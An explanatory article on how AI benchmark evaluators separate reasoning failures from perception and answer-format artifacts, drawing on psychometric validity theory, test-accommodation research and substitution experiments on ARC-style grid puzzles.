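# Separating reasoning failures from perception and format artifacts in AI evaluations

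## What a benchmark score is evidence of

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to test what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Many benchmarks are named after a broad capability such as reasoning or knowledge, and developers and governments treat the scores as evidence about that capability. But a system can also lose points on a reasoning test because it misreads the question, or because it writes the right answer in a format that the scoring program rejects. Evaluators have developed several ways to distinguish these failures from failures of reasoning. They borrow heavily from psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests, which addresses the same problem in testing people.

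Many different failures can produce the same zero in a benchmark's results table. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles on small coloured grids, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. Suppose the rule is to fill every closed outline with red, and a system's answer is marked wrong. The system may have reasoned badly and taken the rule to be "fill the largest outline". The software may have shrunk the image so far that a closed outline looked open, or the system may have seen a gap that wasn't there in a sharp image. It may have found the rule but made a mistake in applying it. It may have had the whole solution but dropped a row while writing out a hundred digits, or reached the limit on the length of its answer. It is also possible that the answer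 key is wrong.

### From the puzzle to the score

In testing, an item is a single scored question or puzzle, and a construct is the capability a test is designed to measure. Nobody can observe a construct directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anyone who concludes from a model's correct answers that it reasons well is likewise postulating an attribute of the model.

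A lot of software sits between a test item and its score. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, the item and any tools or memory, then collects its output. The grader turns the answer into a score, and it can be a simple exact-match rule, a longer program, a person or a second AI model.

An attempt at an item passes through five steps:

1. The harness presents the input.
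2. The system perceives it, in the sense of extracting the information that the item contains. A system that receives the grid as rows of digits has perceiving to do as well, since it must recover which cells touch.
3. The system reasons. In the puzzle, that means inferring the rule and applying it.
4. The system produces an answer in the required form.
5. The grader scores the answer.

The chain is a way to sort errors. It doesn't describe what happens inside the model, which may well go back to the grid in the middle of its reasoning.

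If two systems take the same test, with a harness that presents every item faithfully and a grader that makes no mistakes, three success rates determine each system's score.

| | Perceives the grid | Finds and applies the rule | Answers in the required form | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| System B | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The products are 0.599 for A and 0.596 for B, so a leaderboard would show the two systems as tied. But A solves nine in ten of the grids it reads correctly, while B solves only two in three. Treating 60 percent as the reasoning rate would underestimate A by 30 points and B by 6.

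The multiplication works only if each rate is conditional on success at the steps before it. The 0.90 is A's success at finding and applying the rule *among grids that it has already read correctly*, and the 0.95 is the share of those solutions that it then writes in an acceptable form:

P(correct) = P(perceive) × P(reason | perceive) × P(answer | perceive and reason)

With the rates defined this way, the steps need not be independent, but the 0.90 describes only the grids that A reads correctly. If A misreads mostly large grids, and large grids also tend to have harder rules, then 0.90 overstates its reasoning on the test as a whole. Suppose A would solve only half of the grids it now misreads if it could see them properly. Its reasoning rate over all items would be 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.78. With perfect perception, and the same 0.95 for the form of the answer, its score would rise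 to 74 percent, rather than the 86 percent we would get by applying 0.90 to every grid.

The formula also leaves out lucky guesses. A system will rarely guess a whole grid correctly, but one that misreads a four-option question and picks at random will be right a quarter of the time, which raises its score above the product of the three rates.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) multiplies stages in a similar way for tests of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, but the losses are in the test rather than the system. A pipeline that loses 30 percent of its valid signal in generating tasks, 20 percent in simulating users with software and 25 percent in judging keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 percent. This calculation is much looser than the one for A and B. Caban treats the losses as independent, offers the product as a heuristic bound, and could not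 put a number on the judging stage for any of the five benchmark configurations the paper examines.

### Two threats to validity

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) divides the ways a score can mislead into two kinds. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ because the test also picks up an ability outside the construct or an effect of the testing method. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test is too narrow to cover important parts of the construct. Messick held that every assessment has both.

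Reading is the standard school example of irrelevant variance. A mathematics test full of long word problems gives low marks to some pupils who know the mathematics but read poorly or are still learning the language of the test. Cronbach and Meehl had already pointed out that a low mathematics score means something different if an observer notices that pupils often misread the questions. They recommended watching people work through a test for this reason, and cited a Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

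Messick's definition refers to excess *reliable* variance, which, unlike random error, does not shrink as a test gets longer. A pupil who reads badly will read badly on the next hundred questions too, and system A would still misread about 30 percent of the grids in a test ten times as long. The longer test would narrow the error bars around its 60 percent score, which would only make the wrong conclusion look firmer.

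Irrelevant variance can also raise scores. Messick's examples include clues in a question's layout, a reading passage that some pupils already know, and a musical sight-reading piece that a performer has practised. The equivalent for AI systems is a test item that was in the training data. Irrelevant difficulty that affects one group more than another raises a question of fairness. Test developers look for it by analysing differential item functioning, which means comparing how well groups of equal measured ability do on the same item.

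Underrepresentation is different because every answer on a narrow test may still be a good measure of something. Puzzles about filling outlines might measure that skill well but support no conclusion about reasoning, which on most accounts includes deduction and planning. Reducing one of the two threats can also worsen the other. A teacher who replaces word problems with bare sums removes the reading load but no longer tests whether students can tell which calculation a situation calls for.

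Whether a difficulty is irrelevant depends on the claim the score is used to support. If the claim is that system A can induce rules from examples, A's trouble with reading coloured cells is an irrelevant difficulty, and 60 percent understates the capability. If the claim is that A can solve puzzles shown on a screen, reading the screen is part of the task and 60 percent is a fair figure. The same applies to answer format. When the claim concerns reasoning, a lost bracket is a format artifact, a change in score that has nothing to do with the capability. The lost bracket is a real failure if the claim is that the system can produce input for a program that accepts only one layout.

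Messick made the same allowance for people. Heavy reading demands distort a test of subject knowledge, but they do no harm if the only aim is to predict performance in a job that requires reading. Messick's other example is "mathematical power", a goal that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics in the United States set for schools in 1989. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but mathematical power includes it by definition. Messick called the whole question "tricky and contentious", and there is an extra reason for care with AI systems. Evaluators have to settle on the claim before seeing the results, because otherwise they can explain away any failure as irrelevant or count any failure against the system.

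### What makes a test valid

All this assumes that a capability to induce rules exists and that a test could measure it. Psychologists have disagreed about what such a measurement requires since Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and they called a system of such laws a nomological network. Some of the laws relate constructs to one another, and at least some must relate constructs to things people can observe. They illustrated this with an imaginary test, X, that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern is consistent with a theory of anxiety but not with the rival idea that X measures academic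 ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough bounds on the irrelevant part of a score. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does call for creativity, at least 36 percent is probably relevant, and the true share lies between 36 and 84 percent. They expected further studies to narrow this wide interval.

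Messick shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. In his account, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, so A's 60 percent can support one statement well and another poorly. The measurement theorist Michael Kane later made this approach more practical by asking test developers to write out each inference between the observed answers and the final claim, and to find evidence for each. The five-step chain fits most easily into Kane's version.

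*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. This definition leaves out correlations and theories of meaning. It is attractive if you think a thermometer works because heat expands mercury. But taken literally, it is lenient enough that the grid test could count as valid for both rule induction and perception, since a change in either would change the score.

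Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three accounts for large language models (LLMs) and favors Cronbach and Meehl's. Against the causal account, Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study the internals of models have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick and Kane avoid that problem, but Freiesleben thinks they offer little help in saying what reasoning is, which evaluators need to know first because the term is so disputed.

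Freiesleben's alternative is to start with a theory of how abilities are related and then design the tests. The paper uses Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported model of human cognition that puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task that belongs to reasoning, such as continuing sequences or solving syllogisms, and check that its items are representative and that its scores agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the scores on these benchmarks. Finally, researchers would check whether the scores of many models fit the theory. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. This method is more practical for models than for people,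 because it is easy to run another benchmark on the same model, while psychologists can seldom give the same people that many tests.

The map describes human abilities and may not fit language models. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may occupy a different place among a model's abilities, but defends the human map as a starting point because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. A harder problem arises when the scores do not fit the map. If a model does very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, either benchmark or the map may be wrong, and no correlation can show which. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first. Psychology's own record is also discouraging. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers ever tested their measures against a nomological network the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

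There is evidence that the testing method could obscure the pattern that such a map predicts. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings did not separate "reasoning" benchmarks from "knowledge" benchmarks, and that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. Freiesleben's proposal seems right about the meaning of the word "reasoning", but correlations across many models are a coarse way to find out why a particular system failed a particular puzzle. Kane's approach of questioning each inference separately is more useful for that.

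### How benchmark authors defend their scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how far developers of language-model benchmarks address these issues. The study started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how answers were scored and what the article concluded.

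The reviewers found that 78.2 percent of the articles defined the capability or application they set out to measure, but judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. This is a problem given Messick's point about claims, because without an agreed construct nobody can say which part of a score is irrelevant to it. Just over half of the articles (53.4 percent) gave any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and 35.2 percent compared it with other benchmarks of similar capabilities. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

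Exact matching, which counts an answer only if it agrees with the key, was used in scoring 81.3 percent of the benchmarks and was the only scoring method in 40.7 percent. About a fifth (21.1 percent) required a structured output such as JSON, a strict notation for data that can itself be hard for a model to produce. The choice of items can also make a score misleading. In 12.3 percent of cases, the benchmark relied entirely on datasets that were readily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so good results on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

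These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the other papers had one main reviewer. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and a survey of what authors wrote cannot measure how many scores are distorted. But it is fairly easy to recognise an article that offers no argument for validity, so the broad finding that about half offer none is probably right even if reviewers disagreed on some papers.

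Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and the one that applies most directly to the grid puzzle is to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". If a benchmark requires a strict output format or background knowledge that its developers don't mean to test, they should test that skill separately. They should also let models retry answers that fail only on format, and check any software that extracts final answers from longer responses. Bean and colleagues also recommend studying the errors to see whether failures correlate with something other than the intended construct.

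Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. The GSM8K paper attributes the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would have liked it to measure how much each contributes. The problems also require arithmetic, which the paper recognizes could distort the results. The model tested in the paper had a calculator, but the calculator is not part of the benchmark, so later scores can differ with the testing setup. The paper includes no error analysis. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they have reservations about treating the same scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

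## Changing one step of a task at a time

In a *substitution test*, an evaluator replaces one step of a task with a correct or easier version, leaves the other steps alone and measures the change in score. For example, to estimate how much reading and reasoning each contribute to the difficulty of GSM8K problems, an evaluator could give a model every problem twice, once as written and once as a plain list of the quantities and the relations between them, with the reading already done. If the score rose from 80 to 92 with the lists, trouble with reading would have lowered the original score by about 12 points.

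### Forms of the test

In the grid puzzle, the most direct substitution is to replace the image with an accurate written description of each grid, such as "a blue outline, five cells by four, with no gaps". If the system still gets the puzzle wrong, a misread image can't be the reason. Evaluators can also use this method outside puzzles, for example by supplying only the relevant passages of a long document or telling a game-playing agent the rules before it starts.

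Evaluators can also keep the image but remove the reasoning by asking simple questions about the same grid, such as how many cells are red or whether the outline has a gap. The answers show whether the system can extract the information, but they slightly overestimate how well it does so during the full task, because each question points to the relevant feature. A system that finds the gap when asked about it may still overlook it while searching for a rule.

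To test the answering step, an evaluator keeps the puzzle and changes only the form of the answer. For example, the evaluator might ask a system that normally writes out a hundred digits to pick the right grid from four candidates instead. The evaluator then has to allow for lucky guesses before attributing the gain to the easier form.

A strong model can describe the grids for a weaker model, which then solves the puzzles from those descriptions, so people don't have to write hundreds of them. If the pair scores nearly as well as the strong model does alone, perception probably accounts for most of the gap between the two models. But the strong model's descriptions can also contain mistakes, so the experiment may understate how much perfect perception would help.

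### What the gain measures

The estimate is a subtraction:

gain = score with the step supplied − ordinary score

The gain is the number of points lost to a faulty step, which can be much smaller than how often the step goes wrong. In the earlier example, System A misread 30 percent of the grids, but a substitution test would show a gain of only 14 points, because many of the misread grids were too hard for A anyway.

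The gain isolates a step only if the substitute does the work of that step and nothing more. The most obvious problem is a description that leaks the answer, as "a ring that should be filled" does in the outline puzzle. A writer can also leak part of the answer by choosing what to mention. Someone who knows the rule will tend to mention gaps and leave out a dozen other facts about the grid, which does some of the solver's searching. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) guard against this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* by having a model describe each image separately, so that no description can draw on the comparison between grids that reveals the rule.

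The substitute must also leave the reasoning as hard as it was. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish a purer test from an easier one. Using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic itself easier, whereas taking the same sums out of a story changes only the other demands on the test-taker. The distinction is hard to keep in practice. The list of quantities and relations for GSM8K might make the reasoning easier, because working out how the quantities are related is arguably the reasoning that the problems test. A substitute can also make the reasoning harder. When a large grid is written as rows of digits, cells that touched vertically end up far apart in the text, so a system that reads images well may do worse with the text than with the image.

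The last condition is that the substitute adds no computation. A model that first describes a puzzle and then solves it gets an extra pass over the problem, which alone can raise its score. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step a variable number of times. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favored "jars", and after more repetitions, with no new information, it favored "glow sticks", the right answer. An evaluator can control for this by giving the model the same number of passes and the same text allowance in the ordinary condition, for instance by asking it to draft a solution and then reconsider it.

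Leaks and extra computation inflate the gain, while a heavier reasoning load or errors in the substitute shrink it. These biases can cancel out, so a plausible gain is not evidence that the conditions hold. An evaluator can check for leaks by removing the example grids and seeing whether a solver can produce the answer from the description of the final grid alone.

### Why gains from two repairs need not add up

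Evaluators often want to divide the lost points among several steps, and it is tempting to repair each step separately and compare the gains. Suppose a system reads 70 percent of grids correctly, solves 80 percent of the grids it has read correctly, and writes 70 percent of its solutions in an acceptable form. Suppose also that these rates are independent, and that an easier answer form would remove all the losses at the last step without making guessing easier. The evaluator could then run four conditions:

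| | Ordinary answer form | Easier answer form |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 39 | 56 |
| Correct description | 56 | 80 |

Each repair alone gains 17 points, which suggests 34 for the two together. The actual gain is 41. The extra 7 points come from puzzles that the system both misreads and would have written out badly, which neither repair can rescue by itself. In symbols, where S is the score under each condition:

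interaction = S(both repairs) − S(description only) − S(easier form only) + S(neither)

A correct description adds 17 points with the ordinary answer form and 24 with the easier one, a difference of 80 − 56 − 56 + 39 = 7 points. The measured size of the perception problem therefore depends on which answer form the evaluator uses, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

The interaction can be much larger if the same puzzles cause both kinds of trouble. Suppose a system misreads every large grid and also drops a row when writing it out. Repairing either step alone would gain nothing on the large grids, so an evaluator who tried one repair at a time would conclude that neither step mattered. The gains from separate repairs can also overlap. If a system runs out of space because it writes so much while interpreting the image, a written description and a higher length limit might each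 let it solve the same ten extra puzzles in a hundred. The separate gains would add up to 20 points, but both repairs together would gain only 10.

Evaluators can detect these effects only by testing every combination of repairs on the same items. That takes four conditions for two steps and eight for three, and the number doubles with each further step. The work is still modest by the standards of educational research, because evaluators can give a model the same test repeatedly without earlier runs affecting later ones, as long as each run starts afresh.

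### Test accommodations and the differential boost

Schools face the same problem when they give some students accommodations, such as extra time or a person who reads the questions aloud. An accommodation should remove a barrier unrelated to the subject of the test. If it makes the test easier for everyone, the students who receive it have an unfair advantage. Researchers therefore test students who face the barrier and students who don't, both with and without the accommodation. Under the interaction hypothesis, the accommodation should raise the first group's scores and leave the second group's about the same.

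Sireci, Li and Scarpati reviewed this research in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance* (2003) and found that the hypothesis was too strict. Both groups gained in most of the relevant studies, but the group the accommodation was meant for generally gained more. They proposed counting that pattern as support for an accommodation too, because if other students also improve, the standard conditions may be too harsh for everyone.

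The results varied a lot with the accommodation. In one experiment covered by Sireci and colleagues, reading a mathematics test aloud raised the scores of students with disabilities by 0.76 standard deviations, while the scores of other students fell by 0.20. In another, the two groups gained 0.64 and 0.31. Extra time helped both groups by similar amounts. In an earlier analysis of 20 studies, the average gain was 0.37 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.30 for the others, as you would expect if many of the tests were too rushed for both groups.

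Fuchs and colleagues (2000) turned the comparison into a rule for individual students, a rule Sireci and colleagues also describe. They measured how much each accommodation helped 181 children without disabilities. A child with a learning disability qualified for an accommodation only if the child's gain, after a statistical correction, exceeded the average gain of those children by more than one standard deviation. They called this extra gain a *differential boost*. The 192 children with learning disabilities benefited no more than the other children from extra time or calculators, but they benefited more from accommodations on problem solving. Their teachers recommended accommodations for too many of them, which is a reason to measure who faces a barrier rather than rely on impressions.

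The same comparison works for two AI systems, C and D, that take a set of puzzles first as images and then as text:

| | Images | Text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| System D | 70 | 74 | 4 |

D leads by 30 points when the puzzles are shown as images, but C leads by 1 point when they are given as text. If the text meets the three conditions, nearly all of D's advantage came from reading images, and the original scores are poor evidence that D is better at finding rules. C's 1-point lead isn't evidence that C is better either, because on a test of 400 puzzles it would have a standard error of about 3 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

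D's small gain is as informative as C's large one, because if D had also gained 35 points, the text might have made the puzzles easier in general, perhaps by leaking the rule. D also had room to improve, which comparison groups don't always have. In a study of extra time on a reading test, students without learning disabilities gained little, but any who had finished within the normal time couldn't gain. Similarly, testing a strong model that already scores 98 can't show whether a substitution helps all models.

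### Competence and performance

Claims that C can find rules but can't show it with images rely on the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in 1965. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A fluent English speaker may lose track of a sentence with three nested clauses because of limited working memory, even though they know the grammar.

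Psychologists often substitute one task for another to separate a lack of knowledge from difficulty in showing it. Babies might drop their toys because they don't understand gravity or because they have poor control of their hands. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how researchers had infants look at objects instead of handling them, and found that they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and suggests giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or choosing a different task for each. In one experiment, people saw patterns of visual noise that an image classifier had confidently labeled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When they had to choose from a fixed list of labels, as the classifier did,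 they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.

Instructions can also make a comparison unfair. Millière and Rathkopf describe how Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. The people had received training and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. When Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced. Those models are now old, but an evaluator could make the same mistake with new ones.

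Hu and Frank use the term *auxiliary task demands* for challenges in a test beyond the capability it targets. They asked whether such demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones, and tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, all since superseded. In the demanding version of a grammar test, the model had to say which of two sentences was more correct by answering 1 or 2. In the simpler version, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. On digit-pattern puzzles, the model had to produce the missing digits in the demanding version, and in the simpler version it only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

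The gap between the versions was generally smaller for larger models, and this trend was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. Luck could explain part of the trend on the digit puzzles, since a weak model will sometimes rank the right option first by chance but will hardly ever produce it by chance. Luck can't explain the trend in word prediction, where the score was the probability the model gave to the correct word. If the pattern holds more widely, a demanding format will exaggerate the difference in capability between small and large models.

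For percentage scores, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. This scale accounts for a few extra points being harder to gain near 100 percent than near 50 percent. C's gain from text is 1.50 on this scale and D's is 0.20, so the conclusion about them does not depend on using percentage points.

It is not always clear which demands are auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capability being tested. They apply this definition to a dispute about letter-string analogies. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied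 that a scrambled alphabet requires counting letter positions, which those models did badly without software tools. This reply is persuasive to the extent that models succeed when something else does the counting. It would be less persuasive if the help also identified which positions mattered, because working that out is much of solving the analogy.

Evaluators can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts anthropomorphism, which is being too quick to see human traits in a model, with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called *anthropodenial*, which is dismissing an ability because it appears in an unfamiliar form. Avoiding anthropodenial is a good reason to remove barriers before attributing a failure to reasoning, but evaluators can also use it as an excuse to keep helping until the model succeeds.

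### Can enough help make any system look competent?

Lorrie Shepard, an education professor, raised this objection to school accommodations in Education Week's *Testing Experts Urge Caution on Assessment Accommodations* (1998): "Just because it boosts performance doesn't mean we're getting a valid reading". A differential boost does not fully answer it. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) gives the example of a spelling test in which students may ask for a dictionary. If the dictionary helped students who are learning English but made no difference to native speakers, the results would fit the interaction hypothesis. But looking a word up is a different skill from spelling it, and the native speakers may not have bothered to ask for the dictionary.

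Too much of a reasonable accommodation can have a similar effect. In the 1980s, students with disabilities who received extra time on the SAT, an American college admissions test, typically had up to 12 hours instead of the usual 3 or so. Among those who reported learning disabilities, college grades were lower than expected from their SAT scores, and the gap grew with the amount of extra time. Their college grades were consistent with their high school grades, so the extra time had probably inflated their SAT scores.

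The National Research Council concludes that comparing scores with and without help isn't enough to settle the question, and that researchers need a separate measure of the same ability. For C, that could be a set of rule-finding problems that are normally posed in words and so need no translation from images. If C also matches D on these problems, its score of 75 is more credible. If C falls far behind, the descriptions may have revealed too much. However, a weak correlation between the two measures may only mean that the second test is a poor one.

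Help doesn't always lead to success, which weakens the objection. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, perhaps because they lack the right vocal tract. Researchers removed that barrier for a chimpanzee named Nim by teaching him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone gives a similar case from an earlier generation of image-recognition networks. Nine networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the researchers had ruled out blurred vision as the cause, so the failure probably reflected a real limitation.

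An evaluator can check whether the descriptions in a substitution test give away the rules by providing the same descriptions to a system known to be bad at finding rules. If that system also starts solving most of the puzzles, the descriptions are probably supplying the rules. If it keeps failing while C improves, the descriptions alone don't make every system look competent.

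## Grid puzzles: reading the grid and finding the rule

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to test how well a system solves unfamiliar problems when prior knowledge is little help. Every puzzle has its own rule, with two to four demonstration pairs and one or two test inputs. The grids can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, and the solver usually gets two attempts. The original is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder version in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

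Two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). They were probably better than average, since crowd-workers averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles in an independent study cited by an online post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. AI systems did much worse for years, and people often blamed poor reasoning, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the puzzles favour human eyesight.

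### One puzzle in two forms

The tiny puzzle below uses the rule from the earlier examples, which is to fill every closed outline with red.

```
Demonstration input
🟦🟦🟦⬛🟦🟦🟦
🟦⬛🟦⬛⬛⬛🟦
🟦🟦🟦⬛🟦🟦🟦

Demonstration output
🟦🟦🟦⬛🟦🟦🟦
🟦🟥🟦⬛⬛⬛🟦
🟦🟦🟦⬛🟦🟦🟦

Test input
🟦🟦🟦🟦⬛🟦🟦🟦
🟦⬛⬛⬛⬛🟦⬛🟦
🟦🟦🟦🟦⬛🟦🟦🟦
```

Here is the same puzzle as nested lists of numbers, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

```
Demonstration input:
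((1,1,1,0,1,1,1), (1,0,1,0,0,0,1), (1,1,1,0,1,1,1))
Demonstration output:
((1,1,1,0,1,1,1), (1,2,1,0,0,0,1), (1,1,1,0,1,1,1))
Test input:
((1,1,1,1,0,1,1,1), (1,0,0,0,0,1,0,1), (1,1,1,1,0,1,1,1))
```

The solution is to turn one cell inside the right-hand outline red. (A single demonstration would also fit the rule "fill the outline on the left", but real puzzles have more demonstrations, which help to exclude such alternatives.) Most people will immediately notice the gap in the left-hand outline when they see the picture. In the lists, the gap is a single 0 in the fourth position of the second row, and you have to count along the rows above and below to see that it is a gap.

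Language models have similar trouble with lists. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) found that models given lists tended to look for rules about how often a number occurs and missed rules about shapes. In one puzzle, GPT-4o inferred from the lists that the rule was to pick the most frequent number, but from pictures of the same grids it correctly inferred that the rule was to keep the large connected blocks.

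The models sometimes confused neighbouring cells in large pictures, whereas a list gives the exact value of every cell. But pictures are more compact, because a 30-by-30 grid can take up thousands of tokens (the chunks in which a model processes text) as a list and only a few hundred as an image.

There are also many ways to write a grid as text. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) tried nine, including XML tags, lists of coordinates and ASCII symbols, before settling on comma-separated values. Any comparison of text with images therefore compares one particular text format with one particular way of drawing the grid.

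How a puzzle is presented also affects what published scores mean. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the yearly ARC competition, verifies language models' scores with a harness that presents each grid as an array of integers. Wang and colleagues tested models on images, on the grounds that most frontier models take these tests that way. Their results are evidence about puzzles presented as images, and difficulty reading images can't explain a model's low score on puzzles presented as integer arrays.

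### Describing each picture first

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of giving a model the same puzzle. In the ordinary condition, the model saw only the images. In the other, a model first described each image in isolation, with prompts directing it to things people notice without effort, such as objects and their colours and shapes. The solver then received both the descriptions and the images, whereas in the purest form of the substitution test the description replaces the image.

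The study used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a simplified version of ARC with 5-by-5 grids. Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of line drawings, one of which shares a concept that the other lacks, and asks which group a new drawing belongs to. ACRE shows six scenes in which objects may or may not activate a board, and asks whether a new set of objects would activate it, with "undetermined" as a third answer. The study tested GPT-4o on the first two sets and LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on ACRE. Both models were old when the study came out in December 2025.

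| Puzzles and solver | Images only (%) | With the solver's own descriptions (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 | 12.08 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62.00 | 73.00 | 11.00 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22.00 | 34.50 | 12.50 |

The gains are similar in size but not equally convincing. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on Bongard-LOGO, so GPT-4o went from 12 points above chance to 23. If each ACRE question counts separately, guessing among its three answers would score about 33 percent, and LLaVA-1.5 only rose from below chance to roughly chance. The Mini-ARC gain can't come from guessing, because the model has to produce a whole grid, but GPT-4o failed four in five of those puzzles even when given the descriptions.

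Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o write the descriptions for LLaVA-1.5 on ACRE, and LLaVA-1.5's score rose to 82.5 percent. GPT-4o scored 93 percent by itself. The two models had been 71 points apart on images alone, and GPT-4o's descriptions closed 60.5 points, or 85 percent, of that gap.

They also read the models' written reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, 50 from ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong: perceiving the demonstrations, inferring the rule, perceiving the test input, or applying the rule.

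| | Misread demonstrations | Wrong rule | Misread test input | Misapplied rule | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images only | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, images only | 25 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 73 |
| ACRE, images only | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| ACRE, own descriptions | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
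| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 41 |

With images only, the first error was a misreading in 103 of the 120 failures. On ACRE, 25 misreadings remained when LLaVA-1.5 wrote its own descriptions, and none of them remained with GPT-4o's descriptions.

### Does the whole gain come from perception?

Wang and colleagues attribute any same-model gain "solely to the mitigation of the perception bottleneck". They argue that the descriptions can't make the rule easier to find, because each covers a single image, and that the extra information may make it slightly harder. This attribution relies on two doubtful assumptions, that the descriptions do none of the reasoning and that they add no useful computation.

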